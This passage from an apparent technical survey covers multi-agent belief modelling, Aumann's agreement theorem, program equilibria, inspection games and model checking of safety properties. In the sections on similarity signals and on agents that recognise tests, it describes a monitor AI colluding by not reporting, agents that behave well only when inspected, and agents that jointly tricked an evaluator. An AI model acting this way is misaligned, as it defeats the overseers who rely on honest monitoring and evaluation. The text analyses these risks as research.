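Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. This makes the model computable, but an agent at level l can never represent a partner at its own level. If a level-0 agent assumes that its partner always votes run, then with two votes left it votes stop when its sensor gives an alarm. A level-1 agent expects this, so it votes run even when its own sensor gives an alarm, as calculated earlier. If both agents are at level 1, each relies on the other to vote stop. When both sensors give an alarm, both agents vote run, although the machine is broken with probability 0.64. The lamp stays dark, so each agent wrongly concludes that the other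 saw a clear reading and lowers its belief that the machine is broken to 0.10.

Harsanyi's types avoid the cut-off because their definitions refer to one another. After the first reading, each agent has one of two types, "alarm" or "clear". An agent of type "alarm" assigns probability 0.31 to the machine being broken and 0.38 to its partner also being of type "alarm". For type "clear", these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.22. The four numbers determine every level of belief. If agent 1 is of type "alarm", it expects agent 2's probability of a breakdown to be 0.13 on average. It expects agent 2's estimate of agent 1's probability to average 0.11, and further levels approach the 0.1 that both agents started from. Neither agent has to build the infinite list, but both must assume the same types and probabilities.

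In the third approach, the agents share a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the physical state and what every agent remembers, so an agent's belief about the worlds includes a belief about what the others believe. The runs-and-systems framework described earlier works this way. The agents don't need the same starting probabilities, as long as each has a belief about the others', but they have to agree in advance on which memories are possible. Card players who know the deck can do this easily, but it is much harder for programs built by different companies.

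### Language models that model their opponents

Language-model agents can describe an opponent in words instead of listing its possible beliefs. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the interaction as a POSG and have a language model draw a graph of how an opponent decides. The graph starts with arrows from everything the agent observes to the opponent's action. After each round, the model suggests what the opponent may have believed or inferred before acting, and the program adds these guesses as intermediate nodes, keeping those that recur most often. The model predicts the opponent's next action by working through the graph node by node, using stored examples of its reasoning from earlier correct predictions.

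Cao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three games. In the first, each player names a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should name about 40, but a player who expects everyone to reason this way should name about 32. In the second game, players bid secretly for the water they need to stay alive. The third is a hidden-role word game, in which players using the method also won more often than those using the alternatives.

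The comparison methods included chain of thought, where the agent writes out its reasoning, and tree of thoughts, where it explores several lines of reasoning. With Reflexion, the agent keeps written lessons from earlier feedback, and with K-level reasoning, it simulates what its opponents think. With every method, the agent first played five practice episodes.

| Method | Number game: average win rate | Auction: average rounds survived | Auction: rounds survived against SOM players |
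|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.08 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Chain of thought | 0.35 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.22 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Reflexion | 0.34 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| K-level reasoning | 0.45 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| SOM | 0.53 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

SOM has the best averages, but against opponents who also use SOM (the last column), a player survives longer with K-level reasoning, Reflexion or tree of thoughts. A method that predicts simpler opponents well may help less against opponents who reason at the same level, as with the two level-1 agents.

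Most of the gain in the number game came from the intermediate nodes. Against chain-of-thought opponents, the plain model won 4% of the time. A graph with only direct arrows raised this to 19%, adding intermediate nodes raised it to 51%, and the full method reached 61%. A finished opponent model also helped a weaker language model, LLaMA-3-8B, whose win rate rose from 7% with chain of thought to 31%. But Cao and colleagues measured whether the agent predicted actions, and different beliefs can lead to the same action. They acknowledge that they inferred the graph's dependencies from observed play and have not verified that the opponent actually decides this way.

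### Aumann's theorem

Agents who can talk may simply tell each other what they believe. If agent 1 reports 0.31 and agent 2 reports 0.03, each can tell which reading the other had, and both move to 0.10. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a general theorem about where such exchanges can end. It has two stated premises:

1. The agents have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to all possible states before either received private information.
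2. Their posteriors for some event, which are their probabilities after receiving that information, are common knowledge.

The conclusion is that the posteriors are equal, even if the agents' evidence is entirely different.

The proof uses the chain test for common knowledge. It starts with the set of all situations connected to the actual one by a chain of indistinguishable situations. If agent 1's posterior q₁ is common knowledge, it is the same throughout this set. Agent 1's information divides the set into cells, and the event has probability q₁ within each cell, so it has probability q₁ in the whole set. Agent 2's information divides the set differently, but by the same reasoning the event has probability q₂ in the whole set. With a common prior, the event has only one probability in the set, so q₁ = q₂.

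The second premise requires more than each agent knowing the other's posterior. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, and the event occurs in the first and fourth. Agent 1 learns only whether the state is one of the first two, and agent 2 learns only whether it is the fourth. In the first state, agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But agent 2 cannot rule out the third state, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

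If agent 2 now says "1/3", agent 1 can rule out the fourth state. Agent 1 still answers "1/2", which it could not do in the third state, so agent 2 can rule out that state too and moves to 1/2.

The proof of Aumann's agreement theorem relies on premises that the theorem leaves unstated. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four things that must be common knowledge: that the prior is common, that everyone updates by conditioning on their evidence, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that everyone updates only on truths. If any one of these assumptions is weakened, people can share a prior, have common knowledge of their posteriors and still disagree.

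Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities, which might count against the common prior assumption. He didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### How many messages agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents with a common prior can reach approximate agreement without an impossibly long conversation, however much private knowledge they have. With a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), they can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 times some constant. Each message can be as short as two bits.

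The bound exists because disagreement makes messages informative. After announcing its estimate, an agent should expect the listener's new estimate to equal the announced one on average. When agent 1 announces 0.31, it thinks agent 2 will move to 0.64 with probability 0.38 and to 0.10 with probability 0.62, which averages to 0.31. A large disagreement therefore leads to a large revision on average, and estimates between 0 and 1 allow only a limited number of large revisions.

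However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), two agents each see one fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the flips differ. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from exchanging estimates, although together they have enough information to know the answer. The paper proves that agreement implies accuracy under a condition on how the agents' information combines, called rectangle substitutes.

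Agents can also take longer to agree on what to do than to agree on a number. Two agents with estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 are close, but with one vote left they would vote opposite ways on the machine. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best, and finds that they can need to exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in games that other protocols solve with little communication.

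Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, applies this line of work to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree to within ε on each of M objectives. They need not start with a common prior. For some objectives and priors, any protocol needs a number of bits of order at least

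M N² log(1/ε).

For a narrower class of protocols, the bound has an extra term, M N² D ν, where D is the number of states for a task and ν measures how far apart the priors are. Nayebi also gives a protocol that always succeeds within O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a small set. The first bound supports this only if the number of objectives, M, is enormous, since the bound grows in proportion to M. For 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66,000 bits, or roughly eight kilobytes, if we ignore the constant. With δ = 0.1, the protocol that always succeeds could take more than 10¹⁹ messages. The communication actually required could lie anywhere between these two figures.

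The results for agents with limited computing power are more relevant to hazards. Such agents have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling. Nayebi shows that if two agents' priors differ by only a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before their first useful message. If the priors differ over a one-in-a-million hazard, the agents may need about a million samples. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety. The proof covers one family of sampling protocols, so a method that searches for hazards directly might do better. The agreement criterion is also symmetric, so a group can satisfy it if the humans adopt the AI system's view.

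Aumann's theorem assumes that each agent knows what the other could have observed in every possible state, and how it would have responded. For real agents, this seems even less plausible than the common prior, which critics have mostly attacked. Aaronson points out that messages are useless without this knowledge, because the listener cannot work out what they imply. Nayebi drops the common prior but keeps this assumption. Aumann argued that the assumption does not restrict the theorem, because a full description of the state can include how each agent gets its information. That answers the formal problem, but the agents then need shared probabilities for every way their partners might work, which two programs from different developers rarely have.

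### When the model of the partner is wrong

In the earlier example, agent 1 has had its first alarm and two votes are left. It assumes that agent 2 votes "stop" at every alarm, but agent 2 always votes "run". If the assumption were true, "run" would be agent 1's better choice, so agent 1 votes "run". The lamp then stays dark whatever agent 2's sensor shows.

| After | Agent 1's probability that the machine is broken | Correct probability |
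|---|---|---|
| the first alarm | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| the dark lamp | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| allowing for a breakdown during the step | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| a second alarm | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Even after the second alarm, agent 1's belief is below 0.5, the threshold at which stopping is the better choice on the last vote. It therefore votes run, and the machine runs with a 71% chance of being broken. From the first alarm onwards, agent 1 expects a 7% chance of running a broken machine at some point in the two votes, but the actual chance is 38%. With a correct model of its partner, agent 1 would have voted stop at the first alarm and reduced this chance to zero.

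Agent 1 calculated correctly, and both sensors worked as specified. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, distinguish trust in another agent's competence, the belief that it can do a task, from trust in its disposition, the belief that it is willing to. Agent 1 is right about agent 2's ability to detect a fault but wrong about whether it will act on one. Their example of excessive trust is a fatal crash in which a driver relied too heavily on Tesla's Autopilot. They also prove that no algorithm can check every statement about how such trust will develop, although restricted versions of the problem are solvable.

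The dark lamp is evidence against agent 1's model, but an agent that is certain of its model cannot use that evidence. If agent 1 had started with even odds on the two policies, its belief after the second alarm would be 0.64, and it would vote stop. But it would still vote run after the first alarm, so the chance of running a broken machine would fall only from 38% to 32%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from that first vote, which agent 1 casts before it has any evidence about its partner.

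## When agents can inspect one another

In the last example, agent 1 took a large risk because it had the wrong model of agent 2. It could have avoided this mistake by reading agent 2's policy.

A POSG can represent this kind of inspection without any new parts. The modeller adds each agent's program to the world state, just like a private goal, and lets the observation function reveal some of it to the other agents. Researchers have studied four degrees of inspection:

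| What agent 1 observes about agent 2 | Example | What stays hidden from agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | the lamp, which shows whether anyone voted stop | what agent 2 would do in new situations |
| A similarity signal | one number for how alike the two policies are | everything else about agent 2's policy |
| A simulated decision | the result of running a copy of agent 2's program | what the program would do with other inputs |
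| Source code | the whole program | nothing in the program itself, but its behaviour may be hard to work out |

### Paying to see the other's choice

In a trust game, a truster decides whether to deal with a trustee. If the truster stays out, both get 0. If it trusts, the trustee can repay the trust, which gives both 1, or betray it, which gives the truster -1 and the trustee 2. The trustee does better by betraying, so the truster stays out, although both would prefer that the trustee were trusted and repaid the trust.

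*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Here the trustee is a program whose choice is already fixed, and the truster can run a copy of it to learn that choice. The trustee cannot tell whether the truster has done so. Suppose a simulation costs 0.1.

There is now an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each must be indifferent between the options it mixes, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Let q be the probability that the trustee betrays. The truster's two options are worth

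- trusting blindly: (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q
- inspecting, then trusting only a trustee that will repay: (1 − q) · 1 + q · 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 − q

These are equal when q = 0.1. Let p be the probability that the truster inspects. The trustee's options are worth

- repaying: 1, because the truster trusts it with or without an inspection
- betraying: (1 − p) · 2 + p · 0 = 2 − 2p

These are equal when p = 0.5. The truster therefore inspects half the time, and the trustee betrays 10% of the time. The truster's expected payoff is 0.8 and the trustee's is 1. Out of 100 encounters, the trustee repays in 90 on average, gets away with a betrayal in five, and loses the deal because of an inspection in the other five.

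If inspection costs c instead of 0.1, the same equations give q = c and p = 0.5, as long as c is below 0.5. Lowering the cost therefore reduces betrayals but does not make the truster inspect more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that the inspector's strategy stays the same as the cost varies and the other player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

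The equilibrium without trust also remains. If the trustee betrays at least 90% of the time, inspecting does not raise the truster's expected payoff, so the truster stays out. A trustee that nobody trusts gets 0 whatever it plans to do, so it has no reason to change. Inspection makes trust possible, but the players may still end up without it.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's model of 2004 gives both players full access. Each player submits a program, which receives the other's source code and outputs an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) writes player i's payoff as

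uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)).

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so without inspection both defect.

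A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But this cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

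A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. With ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations lasts 20 program runs on average. A program that always defects against this version meets cooperation only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.15. With three players, each run simulates the two others with probability 0.95, which starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

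The third method is proof. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Against a copy of itself, its reasoning seems circular, since it cooperates only if it can prove that it cooperates.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. Let φ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The program's code guarantees that if φ has a short enough proof, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" can also prove φ. Andrew Critch and co-authors used a version with limits on proof length to show that two copies cooperate when k is large. Running the search is impractical even for small programs, so Duclaux and colleagues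 determine what their programs do by proving theorems about them.

### Similarity signals and partial transparency

Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation with far less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues give each program only a number measuring how much the two programs differ. In their simplest example, player i submits a threshold θᵢ, and its program cooperates if its number is at most θᵢ. The number is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

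If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − x, for a small x. Its program now defects with probability 2x, because its threshold is lower by x and the measured difference is higher by x. The larger difference also makes player 2's program defect with probability x. Player 1 saves 2x and loses 3x, so it does better by leaving its threshold at 1.

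Duclaux and colleagues study the range between no and full transparency. They define a transparency map, an observation function for programs, which takes the opponent's program and returns a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. Each program receives this distribution as its belief and cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α, the caution level, to opponents with which it would cooperate.

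They tested eight programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied the transparency level t, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With α = 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, both players defected in every equilibrium at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, t = 0.14 was enough, while α = 1 required full transparency.

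The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption. For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but no single threshold separates the levels where it occurs from those where it doesn't.

Cooperation between agents can also be undesirable. If a developer uses one AI system to monitor another, the monitor can cooperate with the other system by not reporting what it finds. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that developers control what such systems can learn about each other.

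### Experiments with language models

Similarity signals affect language models too, but the response varies widely between models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and ran ten trials per setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but in none at higher scores.

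In the threshold example, a player that planned to defect more often changed the number its opponent saw, but in Kundu and colleagues' experiment the score was fixed text that defecting could not change. Whether a self-interested player should cooperate then depends on a disputed question in decision theory. Some philosophers hold that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, while others hold that it should consider only the effects its choice causes. The written reasoning of many of the models followed the first view and used the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker.

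The source of the score also had little effect on the models' choices. When the prompt attributed the score to comparisons of random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally disregarded it. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. Anyone who can insert a false score into the prompt could therefore get many of these models to cooperate with an opponent that will defect.

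Other experiments use actual programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether language models can understand strategic code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative class names and no comments, and 84% of the time when every name was a random string.

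Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could also read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where useful. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. But a language model classified 90.1% of the later programs as reacting to the opponent's previous one.

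The agents therefore adapted to each other mainly between games. The experiment does not show how much of their cooperation depended on seeing code, because each program played ten moves in a row, and in repeated play a program can also sustain cooperation by copying the opponent's last move. That requires only the first degree of inspection.

Strategies can also be plain text. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine short documents that each describe how to treat a recipient, and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply every document to every other and to itself. The acting player either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything.

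When Mirror meets itself, its text allows both sharing and taking, and the language model chose sharing. The outcome therefore depends on the interpreter as well as the documents. Glass's game also guarantees that players act on their documents, but a real agent's description of its strategy may be inaccurate or dishonest.

### When inspection makes someone worse off

Inspection helps both sides in the trust game because a lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that inspection can never help the inspected player in a zero-sum game.

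It can even harm the inspector. In one of their examples, player 2 chooses left or right and player 1 chooses up or down, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so without inspection player 2 chooses left and player 1 chooses down, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 always inspects, player 2 can choose right, knowing that player 1 will see this and respond with up. Player 2 then gets 2 and player 1 gets 1. Free inspection adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and if someone pays player 1 to inspect, it becomes the only equilibrium.

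When cooperation depends on privacy, one player's ability to simulate the other can leave both worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business worth 100 to each. The second person would then protect the profits with a password. If the first can easily simulate the second's choice of password, the second expects the first to steal the profits and refuses to join.

Being able to disclose information voluntarily can also hurt the agent that has this ability. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is 90 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2. If the seller cannot prove its price, the buyer does best to offer 90, which guarantees a gain of 10, because an offer of 60 gains only 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average. A seller whose lowest price is 60 then gains 30. If sellers can prove their price, the buyer may assume that a silent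 seller would accept 60. Sellers with a price of 90 then prove it and get 90, the others get 60, and no seller gains anything. This fits a result in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) that being able to disclose evidence leaves an agent worse off in some equilibria but not all.

An agent may also need to reveal one fact but be unable to do so without revealing another. Suppose two agents dispute something worth 10. If they fight, each loses 2 whatever the outcome, and agent 1, which is secretly strong, wins with probability 0.8. Fighting is then worth 6 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2. Both would prefer to divide the prize 7 to 3, but agent 2 offers only half, because a weak opponent would also claim to be strong. Agent 1 could prove its strength by opening its files, but these also show a weakness that agent 2 could exploit to cut agent 1's chance of winning to 0.5. Fighting would then be worth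 3 to each, and agent 2 would need to offer little more than that, so agent 1 keeps its files closed and fights.

Conditional disclosure, which Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied in 2023, can solve this problem. Agent 1 submits a program that opens the files only if agent 2's program is committed to the 7-to-3 division. Agent 2 gains by making this commitment, because it gets 3 instead of 0. However, the agents must be able to check each other's commitments before the files are opened. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical.

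Full transparency also creates many equilibria. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises Tennenholtz's result that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimise its payoff. Some of these outcomes are bad for everyone. Suppose two players can each do nothing, burn 3 of their own money, or pay 1 to fine the other 5. Without inspection, both do nothing. With inspection, both could submit a program that burns 3 if the opponent's program is identical and otherwise fines the opponent. Both would then lose 3, and neither could gain by switching, because any other program would cost its owner at least 5.

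Similarity signals reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the threshold example, any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, so the programs may cooperate all the time or hardly ever. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium cannot be jointly improved on, and that it gives both players the same payoff, for a class of symmetric games that includes their Prisoner's Dilemma and for signals that meet certain conditions. Learning agents do not necessarily find this equilibrium. When two randomly initialised policies took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when Oesterheld and colleagues first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

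### Agents that can recognise a test

The trust game assumed that the trustee cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may become difficult to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. Suppose a trustee that plans to betray recognises an inspection with probability d, and then behaves as if it would repay. Inspecting is now worth (1 − q) − qd − 0.1 to the truster, and betraying is worth 2(1 − p) + 2dp to the trustee. The indifference conditions become

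q = 0.1 / (1 − d) and p = 1 / (2(1 − d)).

With d = 0.4, the trustee betrays 17% of the time, the truster has to inspect 83% of the time, and the truster's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If d is above 0.5, the trustee gets a higher payoff from betraying than from repaying, even when the truster always inspects. The trustee then always betrays, so the truster stays out, as it would without inspection.

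Duclaux and colleagues prove a related general result. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game without inspection, at least when nobody randomises. For example, an inspector who runs behavioural tests sees only a program's responses to the test inputs and learns nothing about its responses to other inputs. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the agent cannot distinguish real situations from tests.

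There is evidence that AI agents reason about their evaluators. According to Duclaux and colleagues, reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the 2026 Hugging Face hacking incident found that agents worked together to trick the evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. These findings do not show how the same agents would have behaved outside an evaluation. Kundu and colleagues compared prompts directly and found that three models defected when the prompt did not mention similarity, and cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Mentioning an assessment may have caused the change, but the prompt may also have suggested to the models that they were alike.

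Reading the source code avoids this problem in principle, because the program also contains the instructions for unrecognised situations. Reading the code is realistic for the short Python programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. But a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical parameters, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network with at least as many parameters as itself. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks to do this.

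## Showing that agents will avoid a dangerous state

Policies with a high expected reward can still cause accidents. For example, when the two agents share nothing, the best policies for the last vote run a broken machine 10% of the time. A safety claim instead limits the probability of ever entering a hazard, which is a world state or set of world states that the system should avoid. In the machine example, the hazard is running the machine while it is broken. The modeller can represent this as a world state by adding a permanent mark that appears when a broken machine runs.

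Let H be the hazard and λ the highest acceptable probability of reaching it. "The system is safe" can then mean three different things:

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The given policies are safe | P(reach H) ≤ λ under π₁ and π₂ |
| Safe policies exist | P(reach H) ≤ λ for some π₁ and π₂ |
| Agent 1 can stay safe whatever agent 2 does | for some π₁, P(reach H) ≤ λ for every π₂ |

If both agents always vote run, the probability of running a broken machine within the first three votes is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. These policies are safe for λ = 0.2 but not for λ = 0.1.

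Let λ be 0, with no time limit, and let agent 1 alternate between run and stop. Each stop vote repairs the machine, so the machine is always sound when agent 1 votes run, and agent 1 avoids the hazard whatever agent 2 does. Safe policies still exist under the other voting rule, where halting takes two stop votes, because both agents can alternate together. But agent 1 can no longer guarantee safety alone. If agent 2 always votes run, the probability of having run a broken machine passes one half at the eighth vote.

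Alternating earns the team at most 0.5 per step, compared with 0.91 for an operator who sees the machine's condition. No policy with λ = 0 does better, because the machine may break whenever it runs, and a noisy sensor can never rule this out. Always voting to stop is also safe but earns nothing, so a safety requirement is useful only alongside a performance goal.

### One action for situations that look the same

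Suppose a tank is either full or empty, and an agent must either add water or drain it. Adding water to a full tank makes it overflow, and draining an empty tank burns out the pump, so neither action is safe in both states. An agent with a gauge can always choose the safe one, but an agent without a gauge cannot tell the states apart. If they are equally likely, it causes an accident with probability 0.5 whatever it does.

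Logicians call a strategy uniform if it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. Policies based on information states are uniform by definition. If strategies did not have to be uniform, a proof could rely on one that drains the tank exactly when it is full, which an agent without a gauge cannot do.

Uniformity matters for the claims that safe policies exist and that one agent can guarantee safety, because checking either one involves searching for policies. If the policies are given, a computer only needs to work out their consequences. In a team, uniformity also applies to each agent separately. If agent 1 reads the gauge, agent 2 operates the valves and they cannot communicate, the team has the information it needs but no safe joint policy.

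### Logics of strategic ability

Formal logics let a computer check such claims against a model of the system, which is called model checking. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, was the work of Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the agents in group A have strategies that enforce φ whatever the others do. The symbol □ means "now and at every later time". If "ok" is true in every state outside the hazard, then

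- ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□ok means that the two agents together can avoid the hazard forever,
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□ok means that agent 1 can do so whatever agent 2 does,
- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□ok, with an empty group, means that nothing anyone does can lead to the hazard. To check given policies, the modeller builds them into the model and then checks this formula.

Basic ATL has no probabilities and treats chance as another player. This makes no difference when λ = 0, because the hazard has probability 0 exactly when no possible course of events reaches it. Probabilistic ATL adds bounds such as "with probability at least 0.9".

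Strategy logic is more expressive because it gives strategies names. A formula can express that there is a strategy x, that agent 1 plays it, and that no other would serve agent 1 better, so it can describe an equilibrium. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) also attaches an observation to each strategy. A formula can then express that an agent stays safe even if it loses a sensor partway through.

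Whether a strategy "exists" can also depend on whose view the logic takes. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, distinguish the view of a designer, who reasons from the actual state, from that of the agents. The designer's version of ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□ok is true whether the tank is full or empty, because the uniform strategy "drain" is safe if it is full and the uniform strategy "add" is safe if it is empty. The agent's version is false in both cases, because the agent does not know which strategy to use. A modeller can avoid this problem by starting the model one step earlier, before chance determines the water level, so that a strategy must be safe for both levels.

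### Why no algorithm can check every case

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can check ATL formulas for every model in which agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. Alur and his co-authors had already announced this result, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, but nobody had published a formal proof. The proof needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□ok, which means that agents 1 and 2 can together keep the system out of dangerous states.

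It encodes a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, in the agents' uncertainty:

1. Agent 3 sees everything and chooses between possible courses of events. At certain times, these possibilities, placed side by side, represent the cells of the tape.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell certain neighbouring possibilities apart, and agent 2 cannot tell certain others apart. Each must act the same way in both members of such a pair, so an action in one cell restricts what can happen in the next.
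3. The transition rules lead to an error state, where "ok" is false, unless the agents' actions reproduce the Turing machine's next step correctly.

Agents 1 and 2 can therefore keep "ok" true forever exactly when the Turing machine never halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine. The strategies the agents need are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' imperfect information.

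The proof assumes that teammates see different things and that play has no time limit. John Reif showed that an algorithm can decide whether a single agent with partial information can force a given outcome against an opponent, although this may take exponential time. If the number of steps is fixed, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a computer could in principle try them all.

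Methods that sometimes give no answer are also possible when a problem is undecidable. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) extracts parts of a model in which the imperfect information does not matter and checks those. Its answers are correct, but it cannot answer every question.

### Restrictions that make checking possible

One option is to limit the agents' memory. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, note that checking is decidable for agents without memory, and that bounded memory reduces to this case. A failed search then rules out only strategies within that memory limit. In the machine example, an agent that remembers only whether it last voted to run can alternate safely. Agents that react only to their latest readings must stop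 at every reading to keep λ at 0, so the machine never runs again after the first step.

Another option is to require the nested, or hierarchical, information described earlier, where the agents can be ranked by what they observe. The machine's two agents can't be ranked this way if neither posts its readings. Checking remains decidable if the ranking changes during play or disappears for a while. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* extends the approach to strategy logic, but the worst-case computation time grows by another exponential each time a measure of the formula's complexity goes up a level.

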